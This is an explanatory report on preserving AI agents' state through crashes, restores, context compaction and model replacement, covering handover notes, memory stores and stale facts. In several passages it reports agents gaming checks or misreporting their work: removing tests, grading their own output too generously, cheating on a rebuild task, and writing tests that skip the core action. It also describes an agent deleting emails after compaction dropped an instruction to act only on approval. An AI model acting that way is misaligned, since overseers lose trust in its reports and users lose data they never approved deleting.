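# Preserving an AI agent's knowledge and operation across failure or replacement

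## What an AI agent consists of and what a failure can destroy

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can use tools and carry out a task over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the next question after each answer, an agent may keep working for hours or months and accumulate notes, stored facts, unfinished jobs, permissions on other systems, and effects on those systems, such as sent emails and payments. Any of this can disappear or go wrong when the agent crashes, when someone restores it from a saved copy, or when a newer model takes over its work. Agent continuity is the problem of keeping an agent usable through such events.

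Most of the tools for preserving an agent are ones engineers have long used, including backups (separate copies), checkpoints (saved records of a task in progress) and standby machines. These tools are not enough on their own, because an agent acts on what it has stored. Even if a backup system restores a file perfectly, the file may hold an approval that a manager has since withdrawn, and the agent may then spend money it is no longer allowed to spend. Research on preserving agents is new, and much of it consists of 2026 preprints with small or simulated tests.

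An agent that pays a company's supplier invoices can run into nearly every problem that affects restored agents. It matches each invoice to an order, looks up the supplier bank details it stored after earlier payments, and asks a manager for approval. Once the manager approves, it instructs the bank to pay. The company limits the agent's spending to $50,000 a month.

### The parts, where they sit and who controls them

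The model weights are the numbers that training produced, and they determine how the model responds to text. Most commercial models' weights are kept on the provider's servers, and customers do not get a copy, but a company can download an open-weight model and keep it. An agent's work does not normally change the weights, so what the invoice agent learns about a supplier is not stored there.

The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions, runs its tools and stores its state. On each pass through the loop, the harness assembles the text that the model will read. This text, called the context window, has a maximum size. It is the only information the model has about the current job, and it is lost when the session ends unless the harness saves it.

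More durable material is stored outside the context window. The memory store holds facts, preferences and procedures that the agent searches in later sessions, in this case the suppliers' bank details. The workspace holds the files and programs the agent works on, such as downloaded invoices and a spreadsheet of what is due. Either can be kept on the company's machines or on a provider's. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let the agent log in to the mailbox and the bank. The company or the outside service issues them and can revoke them. Unfinished commitments, such as an invoice awaiting approval, may be recorded in a task list or only in a sentence in the context window. External effects are changes outside the agent's own system, such as a completed payment, which the company cannot delete from the bank's records.

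The product a company buys determines who runs the systems around the model. A talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, compares three ways of building on Anthropic's Claude models. With the bare model interface, the developer writes the loop and runs everything around it. Anthropic's agent SDK, a software library, supplies the harness, but the developer still hosts it. With the Claude Managed Agents service, Anthropic also runs the sandbox (an isolated environment in which the agent's code executes) and manages the credentials and session records. The same invoice agent could therefore keep its half-finished work in the company's own database or on Anthropic's computers, and where the work is kept determines who can recover it after a failure.

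### What each kind of failure takes with it

| Event | What goes | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of the harness or its machine | The context window, plus any task records or files that existed only there | The weights, a separate memory store, credentials in a separate vault |
| Full context window | Older instructions and results that the harness cuts or summarises | Everything outside the window |
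| Corrupted store | The reliability of the memory or workspace, often with no visible sign | The running agent, which goes on using the bad data |
| Provider outage | Access to the model and to any records on the provider's servers, while the outage lasts | The company's own copies |
| Retirement of a model | Access to those particular weights, usually for good | Memory, files and credentials, which a different model must now use |
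| Deliberate stop or replacement | Whatever the people in charge decide to end, often the agent's credentials | Possibly all of its data |

None of these events undoes a payment, and neither does restoring the agent. Every saved copy has a recovery boundary, which separates the state it restores from the state it leaves unchanged. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) places remote services and payment systems among the state left unchanged. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that none of the new recovery tools for agents removes the need to check what outside services have already done.

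How much a crash destroys depends on how the developer arranged the parts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the company's own service, describes an early version that kept the session record, the harness and the sandbox in one container, a self-contained software environment on a server. When the container failed, the session was lost. The container also held credentials, alongside the code that the agent ran, as Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* points out. The engineers then separated these parts. They made the session a log that is stored separately and that the harness can add to. If the harness crashes, a new one starts, fetches the log and continues from the last recorded event. If the container fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new container, which the system builds from a standard recipe. Edits that existed only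 in the failed container are presumably lost. The engineers also moved access tokens for custom tools to a vault that the agent's code cannot reach. Anthropic reports that the change cut the median wait for a first response by roughly 60%, but it doesn't give the most useful figure, which is how often a resumed session goes on to finish its job correctly.

An agent can also lose an important instruction without crashing. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent running on OpenClaw, a tool for always-on personal agents, to suggest what she might archive or delete from her inbox and to take no action until she said so. The same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces older text with a summary to free up space. In her words, quoted on Willison's weblog, "it lost my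 original instruction". She sent the agent four messages in about three minutes, but it carried on, so she ran to the computer. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. Both rely on Yue's own account.

The compaction removed a limit on what the agent was allowed to do but left its access to the mailbox untouched. Anthropic says that cutting or summarising context involves irreversible choices, and that it is hard to know in advance which text later steps will need. This is a reason to put the invoice agent's approval rule in the payment tool, which can refuse an unapproved payment, as well as in text that a summary might drop.

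A second provider may not be enough to keep an agent running through an outage. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of around two to three hours, according to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told the magazine that a company can keep its own copies of prompts and outputs and a log of code changes, but cannot generate anything new while the model is down. As far as he knew, it also cannot simply hand an existing conversation or its login credentials to another model. The invoice agent's company could still send payments by hand if someone can find out which ones the agent had already sent.

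Corruption is harder to notice than an outage. Suppose a forged email puts a false account number in the invoice agent's memory store. The agent keeps working, the nightly backup copies the false number, and restoring that backup brings it back. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at Omdia, gives ITPro the same warning about restoring the most recent backup after an attack.

Unlike an outage, a model's retirement is permanent, and the company is left with notes and procedures it tuned to a model it can no longer run. Recovery software that doesn't distinguish deliberate stops from failures will restart an agent that somebody meant to end.

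### Task state and memory

An agent's stored task state and memory need separate treatment. Task state records where the agent is in a job. For example, it may record that the agent has matched invoice 118 to its order and asked for approval on Tuesday, but has not yet paid. Memory is what the agent carries from one job to the next, such as the supplier's bank details or the fact that this supplier tends to send every invoice twice.

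LangChain, the company behind the agent-building framework LangGraph, provides a different mechanism for each. A checkpointer saves the state of a single thread, meaning one conversation or job, and a store holds data that the agent can use across threads. LangChain recommends the checkpointer for pauses that wait on a human and for recovery from faults. The simplest checkpointer keeps its records in working memory and loses them on a restart. After a restart, an invoice agent with that checkpointer and a durable store would still have every supplier's account number but no record of which invoices it was in the middle of paying.

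Task state must be exact to the step. Once the job ends, it loses its value and can do harm. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, uses the term "false continuity" for an agent that treats a completed or cancelled task as still open. That is one reason to delete old checkpoints. Another, according to LangChain, is that they pile up and add to delay and storage cost. Memory has to last much longer, and the facts change over that time, so it needs rules for correction and deletion that a two-day job doesn't need.

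Default storage periods can be too short for an agent's work. OpenAI keeps responses stored through its programming interface for 30 days unless the developer attaches them to a conversation object, which has no such limit. If a disputed invoice waits 45 days for approval, the record of the agent's work on it could expire before the job is done. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, keeps an agent's raw interactions for between 7 and 365 days, with a default of 90. AWS says a background process extracts longer-lived memories from these interactions and merges them with existing ones, so a memory can remain after the interactions it came from are deleted. If the invoice agent extracts an account number in January and a payment bounces in May, the message that contained the number may already be gone.

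### How much loss is tolerable

Disaster-recovery planners set two targets. The recovery point objective limits how much recent work an organisation may lose. *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage. An organisation that saves a copy every hour can lose up to an hour of work. The recovery time objective limits how long the system may be down. NIST's definition, as quoted by Ohio State University, refers to the total time that a system's components can spend in the recovery phase.

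An agent's recovery time objective and recovery point objective can differ greatly. Suppliers who give 30 days to pay will not notice if the invoice agent is down for a day, so its recovery time objective can be long. Losing a day of notes about suppliers' habits would also matter little. But the tolerable loss of payment records is close to zero, because an agent that loses the record of a payment and redoes the work will pay the invoice again. People ordinarily set a recovery point objective on the assumption that lost work can be repeated with only a loss of time, which fails when repeating the work also repeats its external effects.

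### Four questions about anything preserved

A restore can meet both targets and still put the wrong thing back. Four questions catch most of the ways in which that happens.

- Is the record accurate, in that it matches what happened or what its source said?
- Is it current, or has the world changed since?
- Is the agent still authorised to act on it?
- Who owns it, and so may copy, correct or delete it?

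Suppose a supplier sends an invoice in March and the agent correctly stores the bank account number on it. In June the supplier changes banks and tells someone in accounts by telephone. In September the agent's server fails, and the company correctly restores the memory store from the previous night's backup. The restored number matches the March invoice but is out of date. More frequent backups would not have helped, because every backup since March holds the same number.

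Authorisation can also fail on its own. If the manager approves a payment on Monday and withdraws the approval on Tuesday, a copy from Monday night accurately records a permission that no longer exists. When scoring recovery, *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) counts restoring a version that a policy had excluded as a wrong choice, even if the agent then repairs it and completes the task. That seems right for payments, where one good outcome is poor evidence that the next unauthorised restore will also end well. Ownership is the least clear of the four, because the bank details concern the supplier, the company collected them, and the only copy may be on a provider's servers.

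Ding and colleagues divide similar ground into six properties of any stored item:

- authority: what permits the item to influence an action
- scope: which users, tasks, tools and times it applies to
- mutability: whether anyone can revise it, replace it or let it lapse
- provenance: which source and which later changes produced it
- recoverability: whether people can reverse the decisions it led to
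- actionability: whether it is a piece of evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment that the agent can carry out

Provenance lets someone check a record's accuracy, and mutability lets the record stay current. Actionability doesn't correspond to any of the four questions, but it determines how rigorously to ask them. A payment procedure needs more checking than a note about a supplier's habits, because an error in the procedure causes wrong payments, while an error in the note wastes a little time.

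In the survey, Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the operations on stored state that each covers. Of these, 269 cover retrieving state and 200 cover writing it. Only 27 provide any rollback mechanism, meaning a way to return to an earlier state or reverse the effects of a bad record. None reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires. Of the six properties, authority appears in the fewest works, at 72.

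The figure of 27 for rollback is uncertain. One person did the main coding, and when a second coder independently labelled 236 of the works, the two agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked for rollback. The count also combines reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing an effect in the outside world, and the last is rarer than the total suggests, according to the survey. The works are only a sample, although the searches deliberately targeted rollback and permissions, which if anything should have raised the number. Retrieval appears roughly ten times as often as rollback, so it would remain much more common even if many works were recoded.

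It is more debatable whether the gap is a fault. Ding and colleagues consider the argument that most agent state is disposable, so overwriting a bad preference takes less work than building machinery to reverse it. They accept this for short-lived state but reject it for state that lasts and has consequences. The invoice agent's draft emails to suppliers are short-lived state that nobody needs to roll back, but someone will need to trace which payments used a false account number. Research papers are also an imperfect guide to products. Wu and colleagues found 12 agent systems with some form of checkpoint and rollback, so the function has reached users well ahead of evidence about how reliably it works.

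## Written records and handover notes

The simplest way to carry work past the end of a session is for the agent to write down what its successor will need. The successor may be the same model with an empty context window or a different model, but either way it starts with the harness's instructions and the files they point to. Perforce's *CLAUDE.md*, an instruction file for coding agents, contains a basic version of this process. Before starting new work, the agent opens the latest dated session log to check what is done, in progress and still open.

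Most of the evidence on such records comes from coding agents. Handover is easier for them than for the invoice agent, because most of their work ends up in files that a successor can open and run.

### Anthropic's progress files

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a design for work that spans many context windows. The company's engineers had run the Opus 4.5 model in a loop with a one-line request to build a clone of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, and it failed in two ways. Early on, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, it found half-written code with no explanation and spent much of its time guessing what had happened. Later, once some features worked, the agent in a new session saw that progress had been made and declared the project finished.

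In the first case the successor had no account of the work under way, and in the second it had no definition of "finished". The engineers' solution was to give the first session a separate job, which is to write four things:

- a setup script that starts the website on a test server
- a list of more than 200 features in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, in which each feature has a description, steps for checking it and a "passes" field set to false
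- a progress file where each session logs what it did
- a first commit in git, a version-control system that keeps a snapshot of the files with a message about each change

Every later session then follows the same routine.

1. It confirms which directory it is in, since it may edit files only there.
2. It reads the git log and the progress file.
3. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that does not yet pass.
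4. It starts the server and checks that the basics still work. For the clone, this meant opening a chat, sending a message and getting a reply.
5. It builds the one feature it picked and tests it in a browser, as a user would.
6. It sets "passes" to true, commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

The agent does the check in step 4 before any new work because building on a broken app tends to make it worse. If the last session broke something, the next one can use the git history to go back to a working version.

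Later sessions may change only the "passes" field. The prompt includes a strongly worded instruction not to delete or rewrite the tests, because an agent could otherwise finish the job by removing tests instead of passing them. The engineers chose JSON because Claude was less likely to improperly overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, a looser text format.

Claude also tended to mark features as complete after running small tests on the code, without noticing that they did not work for a user. Browser tools helped a lot, although Claude could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that used them stayed buggier. Anthropic gives no success rates with and without the files, so the only evidence for the design is the engineers' own account. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Addy Osmani estimates that a developer can build a working version of the design in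 an evening with a script and a JSON file, and that most of what the large companies add is recoverability, security and monitoring.

### A separate agent to check the work

In the 2025 design, the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. A later version splits the work among three agents (InfoQ, 2026). A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds the program, and an evaluator clicks through it while it runs and reports faults. Anthropic made the split because agents asked to grade their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see it was mediocre.

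Before the generator writes any code, it and the evaluator agree in a file on what counts as done. For one stage of a program for making video games, the agreement had 27 criteria. The evaluator also needed tuning. In early runs, it found real faults but rationalized them and approved the work.

Anthropic compared the three-agent harness with a single agent on the game maker, apparently with one run of each. The single agent's game did not respond to input, while the three agents produced a playable one at more than 20 times the cost. A later run on Opus 4.6 took about four hours and $124. In that run, the evaluator found that the record button in a music program switched on and off but captured no sound. If the generator had logged recording as finished, a successor reading that log would have had no reason to check it.

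The two versions also handle a full context window differently. The earlier harness used a context reset, which clears the window and starts a new agent from a handover file. Its model, Sonnet 4.5, rushed to finish as it neared its apparent context limit, and compaction, which summarises the history, did not prevent this. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't rush, so Anthropic dropped the resets and returned to compaction.

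### Compaction

During compaction, the step that lost Summer Yue's instruction, the agent in effect writes a handover note to itself. The harness usually triggers compaction when the history fills 90–95% of the context window, and the model then works from its own summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything the summary omits no longer reaches the model in that session unless it is also stored elsewhere, such as in a file.

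No summarising method can guarantee that it keeps everything the agent will need. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on giving agents larger working memories, argues that because a summary loses information, two different histories can produce the same summary. Suppose that in one history the manager told the invoice agent to hold one supplier's payments until Friday, and in the other she did not. If the summaries are identical, the agent can't tell which history it is in, and it may pay the supplier on Wednesday. A better summarising prompt makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

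According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), exact numbers, exceptions and edge cases are lost first, while the general pattern survives. A summary of the invoice agent's instructions might therefore keep the rule to pay within 30 days but lose the exception for invoices over $5,000.

### What summaries leave out

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) provides the most realistic measurements. It tests four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on long tasks such as reproducing a research paper's code and rebuilding a program from scratch, with compaction forced at lengths between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The compaction length made no measurable difference to task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though the OpenAI models compacted 15 to 28 times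 per run at the shortest length. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research papers with the most frequent compaction and about 0.60 with less.

The summaries preserved the task's rules less well than its scores. In the program-rebuilding task, the opening prompt had three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the one before, so a rule omitted once did not return, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The missing rules did not explain when agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

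Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summaries kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarising model keeps the information needed to continue the work, and the work can continue without a prohibition. The agent can also work out from its files what it is building, whereas an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation.

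Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether losing a rule in compaction changes what an agent does. They modelled the test on Yue's inbox. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, was told to suggest emails to delete but take no action until instructed. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when a scripted message prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with violations. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the violations to 13, still far too many for an agent that can move money.

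In their wider test, Wang and colleagues planted 15 rules in long histories, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. That is much lower than the 81% in the real coding sessions, partly because Wang and colleagues counted only rules that leave the goal unchanged, while over a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements, which rarely get lost. Their test also used mostly smaller open-weight models and, for two of its three datasets, histories stitched together from several conversations. The real sessions are probably a better guide to current products, but summaries still lost about one prohibition in three there.

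Saving the full history to disk, where the agent could reread it, did not improve scores in Salle and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues had better results with a separate list of rules. A small model reads each user message and copies any standing rule to the list, and the harness attaches the list to every summary. This kept over 90% of the rules. On a test where guessing would score 50%, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. For the invoice agent, such a list would also need a way to remove rules and approvals that the manager has withdrawn.

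### Standing instruction files

Many software projects keep a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads at the start of every session. The file typically describes the project, its tools and its conventions. More than 60,000 public code repositories have one. Anthropic tells new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that generating one is "the single highest-value setup step".

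Controlled tests don't support that advice. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on two sets of tasks from real projects, 438 in total. Each agent worked with no instruction file and with an AI-generated one. For the 138 tasks where the developers had written their own file, the agents were also tested with that. The generated files lowered success rates by 0.5 and 2 percentage points on the two sets, differences that could be due to chance, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised success rates by 2.4 points, which could also be due to chance, but they did significantly better than the generated files. The agents followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more, but overviews of the project did not help.

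*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla et al., 2026) had found the opposite on cost, with agents finishing sooner and producing less text when a file was present. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tried to settle the matter with 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The file made no detectable difference to correctness. Claude Code passed 53% of runs without it and 56% with it, while Codex passed 59% without it and 57% with it. Khatri calculated that this small, single-author study would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

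His inspection of near-misses is more informative than the averages. It showed that the agents had mostly failed because of faulty engineering, which no file could have prevented. One file did seem to save time by warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude then ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, though this was measured on only five tasks.

These results are limited evidence about handover notes because the agents started fresh tasks in projects whose code they could read, so an overview mostly repeated what they would have found anyway. Someone taking over half-finished work needs to know what the predecessor tried and why it stopped, and the code may not show either. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out of instruction files what the reader can find elsewhere, and that advice suits handover notes too.

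### Giving the successor something to check

A note records what its author believed when writing it. The author may have been wrong, or the facts may have changed since. The successor can't tell from the wording, because agents that have verified nothing can still write "verified".

The best remedy is a test that the successor can run again, because it replaces the earlier agent's belief with a fresh observation, but a test checks only the behavior it exercises. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists 140 tests that Claude wrote for developer Christopher Meiklejohn's social app. None of them submitted a post, the app's core action. Tests that needed a post created one by bypassing the normal submission process. A successor could not have told from "all tests pass" whether posting worked.

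Some claims can't be tested safely. The invoice agent, for example, can't make another payment just to check that payments work, so its notes need links to evidence, such as the bank's reference for each payment. If claims are dated, the successor can check the oldest ones first, since more may have changed since they were written. A version number shows whether a note describes the current version of a file or an earlier one.

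Suppose the company stops the invoice agent partway through a batch of 30 invoices, numbered 201 to 230. A poor handover note might read:

> Paid about half the batch. All bank details verified. 216 is approved. There was a problem with 217, so skip it for now. Continue with the rest.

The successor can't tell which invoices the agent has paid, so it must either investigate all 30 or risk paying some twice. It doesn't know who approved 216, what was wrong with 217, or what "verified" involved. A better note takes a few minutes longer:

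> I wrote this note on 6 October 2026 at 14:20, when the batch file was at version 4 and the payment procedure at version 12. The goal is to pay invoices 201–230 by 9 October, within the $50,000 monthly limit. Invoices 201–214 are paid and total $21,300. The bank's references are in the payment log, which I last compared with the bank at 14:05. I sent the instruction to pay 215 ($4,200) at 14:18 and have no confirmation, so look it up at the bank before doing anything else with it. The manager approved 216 by email on 5 October (link), but it is not paid. Check that the approval still stands. Invoice 217 is on hold because the account number differs from the one we used in August, and the request to change it came from a new email address (link). I suspect fraud but have not confirmed it. Someone in accounts should phone the supplier on the number in the contract. Invoices 218–230 are not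 started. The standing rules are to pay nothing without the manager's approval and not to email suppliers about bank details.

The entry for 217 is the most valuable part of the note. If the note were lost, the successor could rebuild the list of completed payments from the bank's records, but no system records the agent's suspicion or the reason for it. Documents are good for preserving the purpose of the work, the reasons for past choices, and the questions that are still open. Standing rules also belong in these documents because summaries often omit them.

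Even the good note isn't proof of what it records, so the entry for 201–214 is only as reliable as the bank references behind it. The note also doesn't show exactly where the agent stopped. If the agent carried on after 14:20, instructed the bank to pay 216 at 14:31 and crashed immediately afterwards, the note would still list 216 as unpaid.

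## Saved memory and how it goes out of date

An agent reads a handover note when it next starts work, but it may use an entry in its memory store months later, with no other record of the session that produced the entry. Most studies of how such entries fail are preprints that test agents on invented users and companies.

### From a session to the context window

Before a fact from one session can help in a later one, the system must extract it, store it, find it again and add it to the model's context. Each step can introduce errors.

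In the AWS service, a background process extracts the facts. In Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, the agent calls a tool when it finds something that later tasks will need. In GitHub's (2026) example, an agent notices that three files must always show the same version number. It saves the fact, the reason it matters, and citations to the files and line numbers that support it.

An extractor can miss a fact or save a wrong one. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, ran agents on simulated customer-support, IT and personal-assistant tasks. When they replaced hand-written extraction patterns with a language model, success on IT tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40% because the model missed facts the patterns had caught.

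The store then files the entry, often under a key such as the supplier's name plus "bank account". When a new value arrives under the same key, the store can retire the old one. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) measured the effect over 1,200 queries in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*. With correct keys, the prompts given to the model never contained a superseded value. When the store ignored the keys, 70.3% of prompts contained one. The researchers deliberately changed 80% of the facts in the test, so an ordinary store would put superseded values in fewer prompts.

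A new value can be filed under the wrong key in two ways. If the new account number gets a key of its own, the old number stays active beside it. If it gets the key of a different fact, such as the supplier's refund account, the store retires a value that was still correct, and nothing in the prompt shows that it is missing. Language models made the second error, which is more damaging. Four of them gave a key to over 98% of messages, while a simple set of rules did so for 81%. But only 56–64% of the prompts built from the models' keys contained the current value and no wrong one, compared with 78% for the rules. In public test conversations with no fixed list of keys, no method gave the old and new statements the same key in more than 2 of 32 questions.

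At the start of a later task, the harness searches the store. It may rank entries by date, by the words they share with the request, or by embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An old account number matches a question about the account as closely as the new one does, so similarity can't distinguish them. The search can also return someone else's data. In Deng and Sinchaisri's test, 12% of prompts included a fact about a different person with the same name. When the store held no answer, every plain ranking method returned another person's value instead of nothing.

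Finally, the harness adds the retrieved entries to the context window, where an outdated entry can lead the model to a wrong answer even when the correct entry is also there. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four statements, one of which held the answer to a question. They then replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model, and to 87.8% for the newer Qwen3 14B, even though the prompt explained which statements were newer. Qwen2.5's accuracy also fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, although the text included the right answer every time.

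The effect may be weaker for account numbers. Many of the outdated answers in that test were true in the real world, such as Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "new" ones were false, so the models' general knowledge supported those outdated answers.

### Having the right value and not using it

Mishra and Mishra measured how often agents use the values they retrieve. In their hardest tasks, a user states a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, changes it in another, and later asks for something that requires the latest value. With retrieval by embedding, the right value reached the context window in 55 sessions, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. In the other 25, agents averaged the old and new values, asked the user, or picked the old one. The count relies on exact text matches, which a human check found miss some correct uses, so the true share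 of unused values is probably below 45%.

Memory designs that overwrite old values were more reliable. Across three models, agents completed 70–100% of these tasks with a structured fact store, 80–100% with a running summary and 30–95% with embedding retrieval. A summary that a model rewrites after every session tends to keep the latest refund amount, but these tasks did not test whether it also keeps standing rules such as prohibitions, which compaction often drops.

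To measure the harm from stale entries, Mishra and Mishra added outdated records to the customer-support tasks. With 30% corruption, the success rate of a hybrid of the fact store and embedding retrieval fell by 25 percentage points, apparently because the embedding retrieval returned values that the fact store had replaced. Only this drop stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The success rate of the fact store alone fell by 20 points, which could be due to chance.

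These corruption figures and the count of 55 come from a pilot on one small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The pilot included 9,940 sessions, but only ten sequences of five sessions for each combination of task type, difficulty and memory design. Its cost figures suggest that money is rarely a reason to go without memory. On the easiest support tasks, a session cost $0.00046 without memory and at most $0.00126 with it.

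Task completion can be a misleading score. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the updated-refund tasks when given the full history, while the three main models completed all of them. It quoted the right amount but declined to pay, because the only evidence was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said. The benchmark counts that as a failure, but the invoice agent should also decline to pay when an account number comes only from an unverified email.

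### Two dates for every fact

A stored account number does not update when the supplier changes accounts, so the agent learns of the change only when somebody tells it, which may be after it has made a payment.

Databases handle this delay by giving each record two times. As *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) defines them, valid time is when the fact was true in the world, and transaction time is when the database stored or changed it. Suppose the supplier moves from account A to account B on 3 June. The agent pays an invoice to account A on 6 June and learns of the move on 10 June. The store should then close its original record and add two new ones:

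| Record | Account | True in the world | Current in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | From 1 March, no known end | 1 March to 10 June |
| 2 | A | 1 March to 3 June | From 10 June |
| 3 | B | From 3 June | From 10 June |

An accountant can now check both which account was correct on 6 June and which account the agent had on record that day. The store's present records show that the correct account was B, but the records current on 6 June contained only A. The agent therefore followed the information it had and paid the wrong account, and someone needs to find out whether the bank returned the money.

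A store needs both the date of a change and the date it was recorded. If it keeps only the recording date, account A appears to have been correct until 10 June, so nobody looks for the missing payment. If it keeps only the date of the change, the agent seems to have ignored a record it did not yet have.

The two dates also show which records conflict. *TOKI* (2026), a system for resolving contradictions in agents' memories, defines two facts as contradictory only if they give different values for the same property over overlapping periods. The periods for records 2 and 3 don't overlap, so both records can be right.

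The scheme depends on someone supplying the true date of the change. In the graph-native store, the valid time typically comes from the conversation where the agent learned the fact, so the new account would appear to start on 10 June and the misdirected payment would again look correct. The extractor needs to look for the date the change took effect and mark it as unknown if the message doesn't give one.

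### Changes that nobody announces

The supplier in this example at least reported the change. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice when a later remark makes a stored fact false without saying so. In one case, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, which experts validated, in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario has three queries, for 1,200 in total:

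- State resolution asks directly about the old fact, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- Premise resistance makes a request that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for a bike the user rides daily.
- Implicit policy adaptation makes a request that depends on the new fact but mentions neither, such as a commuting plan for this week.

In the table below, the first score in each pair is for remarks about the same fact, such as when a user who had lived in Seattle mentions a new lease in Portland. The second is for remarks about something else that affects the fact, such as the broken leg.

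| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Implicit policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem, a memory system, with GPT-4o mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |

The low scores for premise resistance matter most for an agent that takes instructions, because an instruction such as "Pay them at the usual account" can take an outdated fact for granted. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the direct changes when asked about them, but objected to only 30% of the requests that assumed the old fact.

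LightMem's records show that when a new remark made a saved entry out of date, the system found the old entry among its three closest matches 60.5% of the time. It judged that only 3.3% of the entries it found needed updating, so the store kept both the old and new entries.

The benchmark leaves out explicit corrections, which are easier to handle, and some of its answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in their boot, and the benchmark's correct answer is that they no longer live there. The user might be on holiday, so asking would be more sensible. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

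### Larger models and misleading dates

A stronger model does not necessarily protect against stale memory. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Unsurprisingly, the models relied on an outdated memory 92–100% of the time when it was the only information available.

In a second test, the prompt also contained the correct value. For example, a calendar listed a meeting in Room B while an old note in memory placed it in Room A. The smallest model followed the old note 19% of the time, and the three larger models never did. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note look more credible, in part by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. In the most misleading version, the largest model followed the note every time, and the smallest did so 63% of the time. Dating the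 note just one day after the calendar entry was enough to produce most of the effect. The larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why false dates misled them more, but the study does not establish the cause.

Ordinary software can create misleading dates by accident. If the invoice agent rereads the March invoice in July and saves account A again, the entry gets a July date and looks newer than the June change of bank.

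Labelling each entry with its source and date raised accuracy to 90% and 95% for the two larger models, but only to 79% and 72% for the smallest and second-smallest. Removing the outdated entry raised accuracy to at least 95% for all four. The study used 300 scenarios with fixed text instead of working tools, and its models are much smaller than those behind most commercial agents. In a partial repeat on Llama models, dates had a similar effect at 3 and 8 billion parameters.

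### Repairs and what they miss

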